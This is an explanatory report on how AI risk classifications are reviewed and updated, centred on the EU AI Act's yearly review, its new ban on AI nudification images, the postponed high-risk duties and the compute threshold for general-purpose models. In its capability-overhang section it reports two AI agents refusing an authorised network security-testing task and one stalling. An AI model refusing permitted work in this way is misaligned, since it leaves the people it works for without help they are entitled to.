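# Scheduled reviews and emergency triggers for updating AI risk classifications

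## What AI risk classifications are and how they get updated

An AI risk classification is a rule that assigns an AI system or model to a category, which determines the duties or limits that apply to it. Legislators write these rules into statutes, export officials use them to decide what needs a licence, and AI companies include their own in safety policies. The best-known set is in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring. Providers may sell systems at the second level, called high-risk, only if the systems meet a set of legal requirements. Systems at the third level carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act sets no rules for systems at the lowest level.

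AI risk classifications go out of date because they reflect their writers' understanding of what AI could do and how people used it, and both have changed quickly. Officials and companies can update their rules on fixed dates or in response to events such as a jump in AI's abilities or an accident.

### Uses, compute and measured ability

AI risk classifications sort systems by their intended use, the computation used to develop them, or the capabilities they show in tests. Any of these methods can miss a new danger or keep unnecessary requirements on a harmless system.

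The EU's high-risk list, Annex III of the AI Act, classifies AI systems by use. It covers eight areas and names particular uses within each, such as sorting job applicants' CVs and credit scoring. A firm can usually tell from the list whether its system is covered, but the list includes only uses that its drafters thought of, which leaves a gap for chatbots that offer emotional support. In its first yearly review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission concluded that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed uses, though it thought that medical-device law and the Act's bans might already cover the worst of them. The Act also treats certain AI "safety components" as high-risk, and its original definition of the term was so unclear that it risked covering systems that endanger nobody. EU legislators acknowledged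 this in the preamble to a 2026 amending law, published on the legal database EUR-Lex, and rewrote the definition.

A compute threshold classifies a model by the number of arithmetic steps used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and extra rules apply above a set number. The EU puts general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP in its strictest class. US officials used 10^26 in the AI Diffusion Framework, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The measure is attractive because a developer knows the number before training starts, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the EU's threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier ability was possible with less compute.

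The research group Epoch AI has estimated that 33 publicly disclosed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It also found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card match the best models of six to twelve months earlier on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. An old model can therefore stay above a computing threshold while better ones fall below it. Moving the threshold would not obviously help. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated online harm campaigns such as voice-cloning fraud and disinformation botnets, and estimated that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. Ordinary business and academic workloads needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work. However, Puri measured the computing power needed to run models,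 not to train them, and did not prove that models so small could carry out the campaigns.

A capability threshold classifies models by measured ability. A developer's safety framework sets a level of dangerous ability in advance, and the developer must add stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models of a new family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that none had reached that level in AI self-improvement. This method comes closest to classifying by the danger itself, but it depends on the test. A weak test misses ability that a determined user would find, and a model that saw the test questions during training scores above its real ability and may get safeguards it doesn't need.

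*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, ranks training compute, benchmark scores and dangerous-capability tests from cheapest and crudest to most expensive and most accurate. It recommends using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling", so a large training run is enough to place a model in a higher tier, but a model with a smaller training run can still be placed there.

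### Schedules, triggers and lag

A scheduled review is a reassessment of a classification that is due on a set date regardless of events, such as the European Commission's yearly review of the high-risk list. An event trigger is a defined or recognised event, such as a test result or an incident, that starts a reassessment at once. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models contains several. One requires developers who sign the code to update their safety reports on the riskiest models when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has new tools or more computing power to run on.

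Scheduled reviews and emergency triggers each start a reassessment, which may raise the classification, lower it, or leave it unchanged. A trigger gives a false alarm if it fires when the risk has not changed enough to justify reclassification.

Classification lag is the time between a change in actual risk and the date a revised classification takes effect. It has four parts, which can differ greatly in length.

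- **Noticing** runs until somebody with the power to act learns of the change. For systems that a company uses only in-house this can take very long, because, as Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to find out what internal systems exist.
- **Deciding** is the work of weighing the evidence and reaching a conclusion. For its first yearly review the Commission analysed incidents reported up to 31 May 2025. It sent the finished report to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 20 May 2026.
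- **Adopting** turns the conclusion into binding text. The Commission can change the uses on the high-risk list by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Changing the list of banned practices takes a new law.
- **Complying** is the time that firms get to adjust. The AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, and the rules for listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026.

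Scheduled reviews limit how long a change can go unexamined, and emergency triggers are meant to prompt a review without waiting for the next scheduled one. Spotting the need for an update sooner doesn't shorten the time it takes to adopt the update and comply with it, so a law that takes three years to apply will still take three years.

### Regulatory certainty and capability overhang

Regulatory certainty is the ability of firms and the public to know in advance which rules will apply and when they will change. In practice, a firm can know which rules will apply but be wrong about when. A firm that read the AI Act in 2024 could see that the rules for its recruitment software would start on 2 August 2026. It had read the right rules, but their start date was postponed by sixteen months, partly because the European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that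 firms were to follow.

Precise rules give the most certainty and probably become outdated the fastest. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a study of how well rules work for new training methods, still defends specific rules, on the ground that vague ones mean little. But leaving a precise rule unchanged does not preserve certainty forever. In April 2026 Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the EU's compute threshold as a relic of 2023 technology that experts and governments wanted updated, while the Commission had not committed to updating it. A developer with a model just above the threshold could know exactly what the rule was but not how long it would last.

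Capability overhang usually means abilities that a system already has but that nobody has yet drawn out. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark applied the phrase to GPT-4 in March 2023, saying that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, so nobody knew the full extent of its possible misuse (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase more loosely, for the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it.

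An experiment that Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 438* shows what it takes to draw out an AI system's ability. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI asked ten security professionals and a range of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional found between 3 and 13. Three of the existing agents found none, because two refused the task and one stalled early. The researchers then used their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, which is software that gives a language model a supervisor, sub-agents and a step for sorting results. With it, AI performed at the level of the professionals. Clark concluded that today's systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear". The two refusals reflect the models' safeguards more than their ability, but a tester who recorded only the scores would have found no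 danger in any of the three agents.

Researchers and commentators disagree about how large the overhang is. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks systematically understate ability because they typically report one model's accuracy on a single run. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guessed that the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to bring out much of the ability that is easy to reach. The same writer allowed that messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check, may be an exception. This exception matters a great deal for risk classification because few dangerous tasks have answers that are easy to check.

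Overhang, the ability in a model that nobody has yet drawn out, is one cause of the gap between what AI can do and what the rules reflect. Officials and companies reclassify on evidence such as test scores, incidents and user reports, and ability that nobody has drawn out produces none. When somebody builds a better scaffold, a model that thousands of people already use under light rules can suddenly do something it could not do the week before. A compute threshold will not register the difference, because the model's training compute has not changed. The gap can also open without overhang. The Commission knew that chatbots can act as therapists, but its list had no category for them.

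### The case for scheduled review

Left alone, officials tend not to reopen old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, observed that change often comes only from a "reality bites back" failure, when a rule has visibly failed to prevent a calamity or its opponents have eroded its legitimacy. Under their alternative, planned adaptation, an agency commits in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and gathering new evidence for the review. The commitment binds officials who would rather not look. If the review has a set date, researchers also know when their findings will count, and firms know when to expect a change.

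Scheduled reviews can also remove unnecessary burdens. Emergency triggers mostly respond to alarming events, so without a scheduled review, a system that turns out to be harmless may stay in a strict class indefinitely. McCray and his co-authors found that US officials relaxed some air-quality standards and tightened others when they reviewed them under a statutory timetable.

In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener propose reviewing regulations more often where circumstances change faster and less often where each review costs more. By that reasoning, AI risk classifications should be reviewed at short intervals. Bennear and Wiener also found that agencies are more likely to carry out a review when a statute requires one "every X years" than when it requires one "periodically".

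Scheduled reviews have a less encouraging record than the theory suggests. McCray and his co-authors examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules and found only five that met their definition. Six of the rejected cases had promised regular reviews, but the researchers could not confirm that these took place. Bennear and Wiener likewise found that periodic reviews were common in law but inconsistent in practice, partly because agencies lacked staff and sometimes because they feared the consequences of unsettling the people they regulate.

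### The case for event triggers

The argument for emergency triggers starts from how quickly AI models improve. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, a finding cited in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch AI's count, the top model on its capability index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change roughly seven times between yearly reviews. A new top model may not bring a new danger, but a dangerous one could be released the day after a review closed and go unexamined for a year.

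A trigger starts a review when there is something to assess. Kwon and Casper credit the EU's Code of Practice with tying reassessment to changes in capability instead of calendar dates. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores national AI laws. For updating, it gives its top mark to laws that name specific technological advances as triggers for review, and a lower mark to laws that have only a clear process of regular review. Triggers also save effort. If Bennear and Wiener are right that repeated reviews use up scarce staff time, it makes sense to use that time when the facts have changed.

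Kwon and Casper point out that under the Code of Practice, and under the California and New York laws on frontier AI, the developer largely decides whether circumstances have changed enough to trigger a review. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with more training, new tools and new ways of working. By March it may be a substantially different system, but if the company judges each adjustment too small to matter, none of them triggers a review. The two state laws do require a quarterly report on the risks of internal use, which provides an eventual check, but regulators receive a summary and not the test data behind it.

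## The EU's yearly review of its high-risk and banned lists

Every year the European Commission must check whether the AI Act's high-risk list (Annex III) and its list of banned practices (Article 5) need updating. It has completed this check once, in May 2026. By then a scandal over AI-made nude pictures had already led legislators to agree on a new ban. The scheduled review and the event-driven change both dealt with the same gap in the law, so it is possible to compare how long each took.

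### From yearly assessment to binding change

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess "once a year" from August 2024 whether the high-risk or banned list needs amending, and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the AI Act, must develop a method for judging risk, and member states must supply information on request. The article sets no date for sending the findings, and the Commission delivered its first report more than nine months after the first year ended in August 2025.

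The yearly review duty lasts only as long as the Commission's power to change the high-risk list by delegated act. Under the text as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), that power runs for five years from August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension, and either can revoke it at any time. On a literal reading, revoking the power would also end the yearly check on the bans, even though the Commission cannot change the bans by delegated act.

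Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within one of the eight areas the list already covers (biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes) and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission considers what the system is for, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. In its first report, the Commission wrote that neither new technology nor public concern is enough without a demonstrable risk comparable to those on the list. Because harm is easiest to demonstrate after it has happened, the test favours late additions.

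To remove a use from the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The second condition is hard to meet because every listed use carries duties meant to protect people. It would probably be easiest to meet where another EU law already imposes similar duties.

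Article 97 of the Act governs how the Commission's decision becomes law. The Commission first consults experts named by the member states, then adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can enter into force before the period ends if both institutions tell the Commission that they will not object. The Commission would use the same procedure to change the compute threshold for general-purpose models.

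Unlike some other EU laws, Article 97 has no urgency procedure, and the 2026 amendments did not add one. Under *Section III Miscellaneous Provisions*, a passage of EU law kept on the UK's legislation website, a delegated act can apply without delay if the Commission gives reasons for the urgency, but the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the Council later objects. Under the AI Act, the Commission cannot add a dangerous new use to the list until the waiting period ends, unless Parliament and the Council both waive it, which they could do within days in a real emergency.

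The Commission cannot create a ninth high-risk area or widen an existing one on its own. Those changes, like changes to the bans, require ordinary legislation, which the Commission proposes and Parliament and the Council must both adopt. The Commission must evaluate the areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, rather than yearly. If it overlooks a danger outside the eight areas in 2028, it might not consider that danger until 2032. These dates are deadlines, however, and the Act lets the Commission propose amendments earlier if they are necessary.

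The yearly check covers the banned list, but the Act gives no criteria for reviewing it. The Commission inferred two criteria from the purpose of the bans. An unlisted practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws must leave a gap that calls for a ban.

### What the first review examined

The Commission drew on member states, a public consultation and a database of incidents. It consulted the member states in May and June 2025 through subgroups of the AI Board, where national representatives meet. Most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine member states confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of the high-risk list, seven of them in writing. They argued that it was too early to tell. The bans had applied only since February 2025, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026. The high-risk duties had not taken effect, and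 the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

This argument holds for assessing how well the rules work, because nobody can judge how well a duty protects people before it applies. It is much weaker on whether a list omits a harmful use of AI, because evidence of that use can exist long before the duties start, as it did for AI-made nude images.

A few governments did suggest additions. One proposed a ban on AI systems built to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered such systems well enough. Others suggested personalised learning tools and systems that help officials decide on driving licences, firearms licences or permits to handle explosives. The Commission found little evidence that either carried a risk comparable to that of the listed uses.

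The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, 409 of them from organisations, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society groups. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. The Commission reported that a substantial number of respondents thought the lists adequate, but it counted everybody who left the question blank as satisfied. Many respondents may have had nothing to say about the lists, because most of the consultation was about how to apply the high-risk rules.

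Several respondents pointed out that the entry on essential services does not clearly cover tenant screening or systems that decide who can get a telephone or utility contract. The entry's insurance provision covers life and health policies but not car or home insurance. Others wanted the list to include debt collection or systems that influence decisions on forced evacuations. The Commission chose to monitor most of these issues or clarify them in its guidelines.

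The Commission looked for evidence of harm in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to collect reports of AI-related harm, mainly from the news. The monitor held 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half, such as copyright disputes and privacy violations, fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About 10% concerned AI in regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which the yearly review does not cover. After setting aside further groups, the Commission closely examined about 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,100. Around two thirds of those concerned practices that were banned or might deserve a ban, and the rest fell within the eight high-risk areas.

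Many of the incidents in the high-risk areas matched uses already on the list, such as software that scans job applicants' CVs or an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit for fraud. The Commission judged others, such as cameras that detect traffic offences, less serious than the listed uses. One large group of incidents, political disinformation campaigns, falls within the area of democratic processes but does not clearly match any use listed there. The Commission noted that transparency duties and other laws cover part of this problem, and promised to clarify in its guidelines whether some of these systems count as tools for influencing elections.

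The Commission acknowledged that the summaries of incidents were often too short to classify them and that many of the events happened outside Europe. It also set aside hypothetical incidents, those that had caused no harm when they were reported, which matters more for the speed of updating. The yearly review, as the Commission ran it, therefore responds to harm that has already happened, and it would probably have excluded a laboratory finding that a model had a dangerous new ability.

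The Commission proposed no change to the high-risk list. On the banned list, it noted a "potential regulatory gap" for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It wrote that a fuller evaluation of the bans would be possible only after they had applied for at least a year, although they had already applied for more than fifteen months by the report's date, 20 May 2026. It also described the postponement of the high-risk duties as still under negotiation, almost two weeks after negotiators had reached a provisional deal. Officials had probably written much of the text well before it was published.

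Much of the updating is likely to happen in the guidelines, because the Commission can use them to decide what an existing entry covers without a delegated act. They were still a draft in July 2026, when the law firm Paul Weiss summarised them. Under the draft, if a provider's marketing and documentation make a high-risk use feasible and foreseeable, a general clause in its terms of service forbidding that use does not take the system out of the high-risk class. The draft also treats an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps on its own, as a whole, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by showing that each step is harmless.

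### Why companion and self-help chatbots stayed off the list

One member state asked the Commission whether chatbots that offer emotional support should count as high-risk, and many respondents to the consultation raised the same concern about AI companions. The Commission accepted that these systems affect people's decisions about their mental health and may handle sensitive data, but it left them off the high-risk list.

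No listed use describes emotional support or companionship, so the list covers a chatbot offering these only if some other feature qualifies. For example, a chatbot designed to recognise users' emotions is already high-risk under the biometrics heading. Medical-device law probably applies if the maker markets the chatbot for a specific mental health condition, and the existing bans may apply if it manipulates users or exploits their vulnerabilities. All such chatbots must tell users they are talking to a machine. The Commission wanted to see how these rules worked in practice before it considered adding an entry.

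The case for waiting is that the duty to tell users they are talking to a machine did not yet apply when the Commission did its work, and that Article 7 requires evidence of comparable risk. But the current rules depend heavily on how a company describes its product. Two chatbots with the same model and the same users can fall under very different rules if one maker promises to treat depression and the other promises companionship. Telling users that the chatbot is a machine also does little for those who already know this and have come to depend on it.

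The Commission did not say which of the eight areas could cover companion chatbots. Essential services might, if read broadly. If none can, the Commission could not add the chatbots by delegated act even with strong evidence, and legislators would have to create a new area. The evaluation of the areas is due by August 2028. The 2026 amending law took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, a proposal made in August 2028 would become law in spring 2029, and firms would then need time to comply.

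### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The gap that the Commission noted comes from the wording of the original bans. Article 5 already prohibited systems that deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities so as to cause them significant harm. The victim of a "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude, is usually not the person using it. The Commission therefore concluded that neither ban applied, since these apps do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

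The Commission's incident data already contained many cases by the end of May 2025, and several respondents raised nude images and degrading deepfakes in the consultation that summer. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the amending law, a package meant to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties.

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI developed and built into the social network X. Early in 2026, users made thousands of nude pictures of adults and children with it, which provoked outrage around the world, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Paul Weiss reported that the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, each opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images such as Grok's.

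In March Parliament adopted its position on the amending law, including the ban, by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes the ban as introduced in the wake of the Grok scandal. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, said that Parliament had fought for it. In the preamble, the legislators explained the ban without naming a company, writing that nudification apps had spread so far that an explicit prohibition was urgent. The complaints and incidents from 2025 show that the problem was known before Grok, so the scandal seems to have made the ban a priority, though it is impossible to know how long the ban would have taken without it.

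| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | Last incidents in the Commission's data | – |
| 18 July 2025 | Consultation closes | 48 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the amending law | 124 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position, with the ban | 127 |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional deal | 42 |
| 20 May 2026 | Commission publishes its first yearly review | 13 |
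| 16 June 2026 | Parliament gives final approval | 27 |
| 27 July 2026 | Amending law enters into force | 41 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban starts to apply | 128 |

The yearly review reported the gap thirteen days after negotiators had agreed to close it, but its evidence predated the scandal. The scheduled process therefore detected the problem before the scandal did. It was much slower to lead to a decision because Article 112 does not require the Commission to publish findings quickly, or Parliament and the Council to respond to them.

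Legislation changed the Act quickly in this case, though it would normally be the slowest route. The amending law entered into force 123 days after Parliament took its position, about as long as the objection period for a delegated act, which starts only after the Commission has decided on the change. Much of this speed was due to luck. A suitable bill was already under negotiation when the scandal broke, and Parliament and the Council were keen to pass it before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have started, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reported. If the scandal had broken in the autumn of 2026, no such bill would have been available. The original Act took about three years from the Commission's proposal to publication.

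Even with this luck, the classification lag was long. It was eighteen months counting from the end of May 2025, by which time the Commission's data already included many such cases, and about eleven months counting from the start of 2026. More than four of those months were time that legislators gave companies to comply after the law had entered into force.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows someone to handle it, such as police investigating a crime. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably produces such content and lacks reasonable safeguards. People who use AI systems for work break the ban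 only if they set out to make the material. According to Jarovsky's newsletter post *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

According to the preamble, a provider of a general system has adequate safeguards if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The legislators listed examples, such as filtering training data and blocking certain prompts, but did not require any of them. Providers will have to adopt better safeguards as they appear, without anybody amending the law. This avoids one kind of lag, but a provider cannot be certain in advance that a regulator will accept the measures it has chosen.

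A rule may change little when it first takes effect. A day after the ban started to apply, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. The week before, according to The Brussels Times, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. On the ban's first day, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta on how they were keeping such apps off their platforms, Benton (2026) reported for Euronews in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*. It is too early to tell whether the sites will disappear, but the enforcement gaps in the three countries show that the lag can continue after the legal date.

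### Postponing the high-risk duties

The same law that added a ban also delayed the duties for systems on the high-risk list by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Public authorities that use high-risk systems, and the companies that supply them, have until August 2030 to comply in some cases. Systems on the market before the new dates are partly exempt until their makers change them significantly.

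The Commission had first proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Parliament replaced this event trigger with fixed dates, citing "predictability and legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fixed dates let firms plan ahead, but firms also take on the risk, as Paul Weiss pointed out, that the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

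The main argument for the delay was that firms lacked the means to comply. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows the official European standards, so firms with standards to follow don't have to work out alone what the law requires. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. According to a European Parliament research note, the standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Many member states were also late in setting up authorities to supervise the rules. In the preamble to the amending law, legislators wrote that starting on time would have raised costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. Arba Kokalari, who steered the law through Parliament with McNamara, told entrepreneurs that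 Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that companies would stay in Europe.

The delay drew criticism from both directions. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. They worry that people who apply for a job or a loan will go without its protection for sixteen more months because of problems in the standards bodies and national administrations. Legislators decided in 2024 that recruitment software and credit scoring were dangerous enough to need special duties, and nothing in the reasons for the delay suggests that these systems have become safer since.

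Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, objects for the opposite reason: she thinks the Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems. If so, a delay fixes nothing, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time. Paul Weiss likewise advised its clients to treat the package as a modest delay rather than a relaxation. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, legislators will face the same choice again, and firms that remember 2026 may reasonably expect another postponement. That expectation alone could weaken the fixed dates, because a firm that doubts a deadline has less reason to spend money on meeting it.

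The postponement also came late, as the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. The deal in May had made the postponement likely, but companies that went by the law in force had to keep preparing for August until the last week of July.

The amending law also lowered the classification of some systems. It took AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope and left it to machinery law, which the Commission must supplement with equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Under its new definition of a safety component, features that only assist users or optimise performance no longer make a system high-risk unless their failure would endanger somebody. None of these changes came from the yearly review, which does not cover AI in regulated products.

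In the first review, member states and the Commission argued that they needed experience with the high-risk duties before changing the list. Because of the delay, they will have no such experience before December 2027. If the Commission keeps to that argument, the 2026 and 2027 reviews will have little more to go on than the first, apart from new incidents and early enforcement of the bans.

The second yearly assessment was due in 2026, and the Commission promised to publish its findings once it had finished. No second report appeared to have come out by early December. According to Uuk, the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview on 16 November of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The first report came out almost a year after its evidence cutoff, so the findings for 2026 may not reach Parliament and the Council until well into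 2027.

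## The EU's compute threshold and designation power for general-purpose models

The yearly review covers the high-risk and banned lists but not general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The AI Act classifies the most capable of these models as having "systemic risk", mainly based on how much computation was used to train them. When a model crosses the compute threshold, its developer has two weeks to report it. The threshold has no review date and has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023.

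The threshold matters to developers because systemic-risk models carry extra obligations. According to Pinsent Masons, their developers must assess and reduce the risks the models pose across the EU, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattacks, and test them, including by deliberately attacking them. They also lose the exemptions that the Act gives to some free and open-source models.

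### How a model enters the class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act's preamble, reproduced on the Commission's *Recital 111* page, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also accepts that a model's full capabilities may become clear only after release. The Act therefore uses compute as a proxy, presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

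For estimating the number in advance, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend a simple formula in most cases:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, two to run the model and four to adjust it. This formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. By the formula, the model crossed the EU's threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training.

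Under the preamble, the legal compute count goes beyond a single training run to include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues against counting synthetic data because developers cannot isolate the compute used to generate the portion that ends up in the final training set. Whether this compute counts could determine how a model near the threshold is classified.

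According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The two-week period can therefore start before training does. Erben and colleagues suggest starting it when the developer commits its chips to the run, which is usually a few days to two weeks before training begins. Since training typically takes two to six months, the Commission could learn of a new systemic-risk model long before anyone can test it.

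When notifying the Commission, a developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to prove this, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The absence of risk is hard to prove before training, when there is no model to examine, though a developer can point to similar models that already exist.

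The duty to notify also applies to a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But Article 51 sets no benchmark or score for deciding this, so a developer that prefers to stay out of the class can easily conclude that its model falls short.

The Commission can itself put such a model in the class, through a decision called designation. It can do this on its own initiative, after an alert from independent experts, or when it discovers a model that the developer should have reported. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute used and the types of input and output. The preamble also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission weighs these criteria together, so it can designate a model with modest compute that reaches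 a very large number of people.

The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months. Article 52 does not provide this option for a developer whose model entered the class through the compute presumption. That developer can object when it notifies the Commission, but after that an ageing model is likely to leave the class only if the Commission raises the threshold.

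### How an expert alert works

The experts who can send an alert sit on the scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Its 60 members started on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) lists frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and industry among their backgrounds.

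The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence. At least four fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they are apparently not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

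According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. More than half of the panel's 60 members must support it.

The panel may struggle to gather the evidence because developers hold most of the information it would need about their models. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer only if a third of its members agree, and the AI Office then decides whether the demand is necessary and proportionate. A full panel needs 20 votes to request evidence and 31 to send the alert.

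The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. It then decides whether to use the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or require the developer to act, and it must inform the AI Board before using them. Otherwise it closes the alert and does not have to give reasons. *Recital 163*, a page on the European Commission's website, reproduces a passage of the preamble that describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding text of Article 90 is weaker, providing only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Commission may then designate the model, but it has no deadline for that decision.

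An alert is therefore an event trigger that guarantees only a quick look. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts between August 2025, when developers' duties began, and August 2026, when it gained full powers to investigate. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months of that period.

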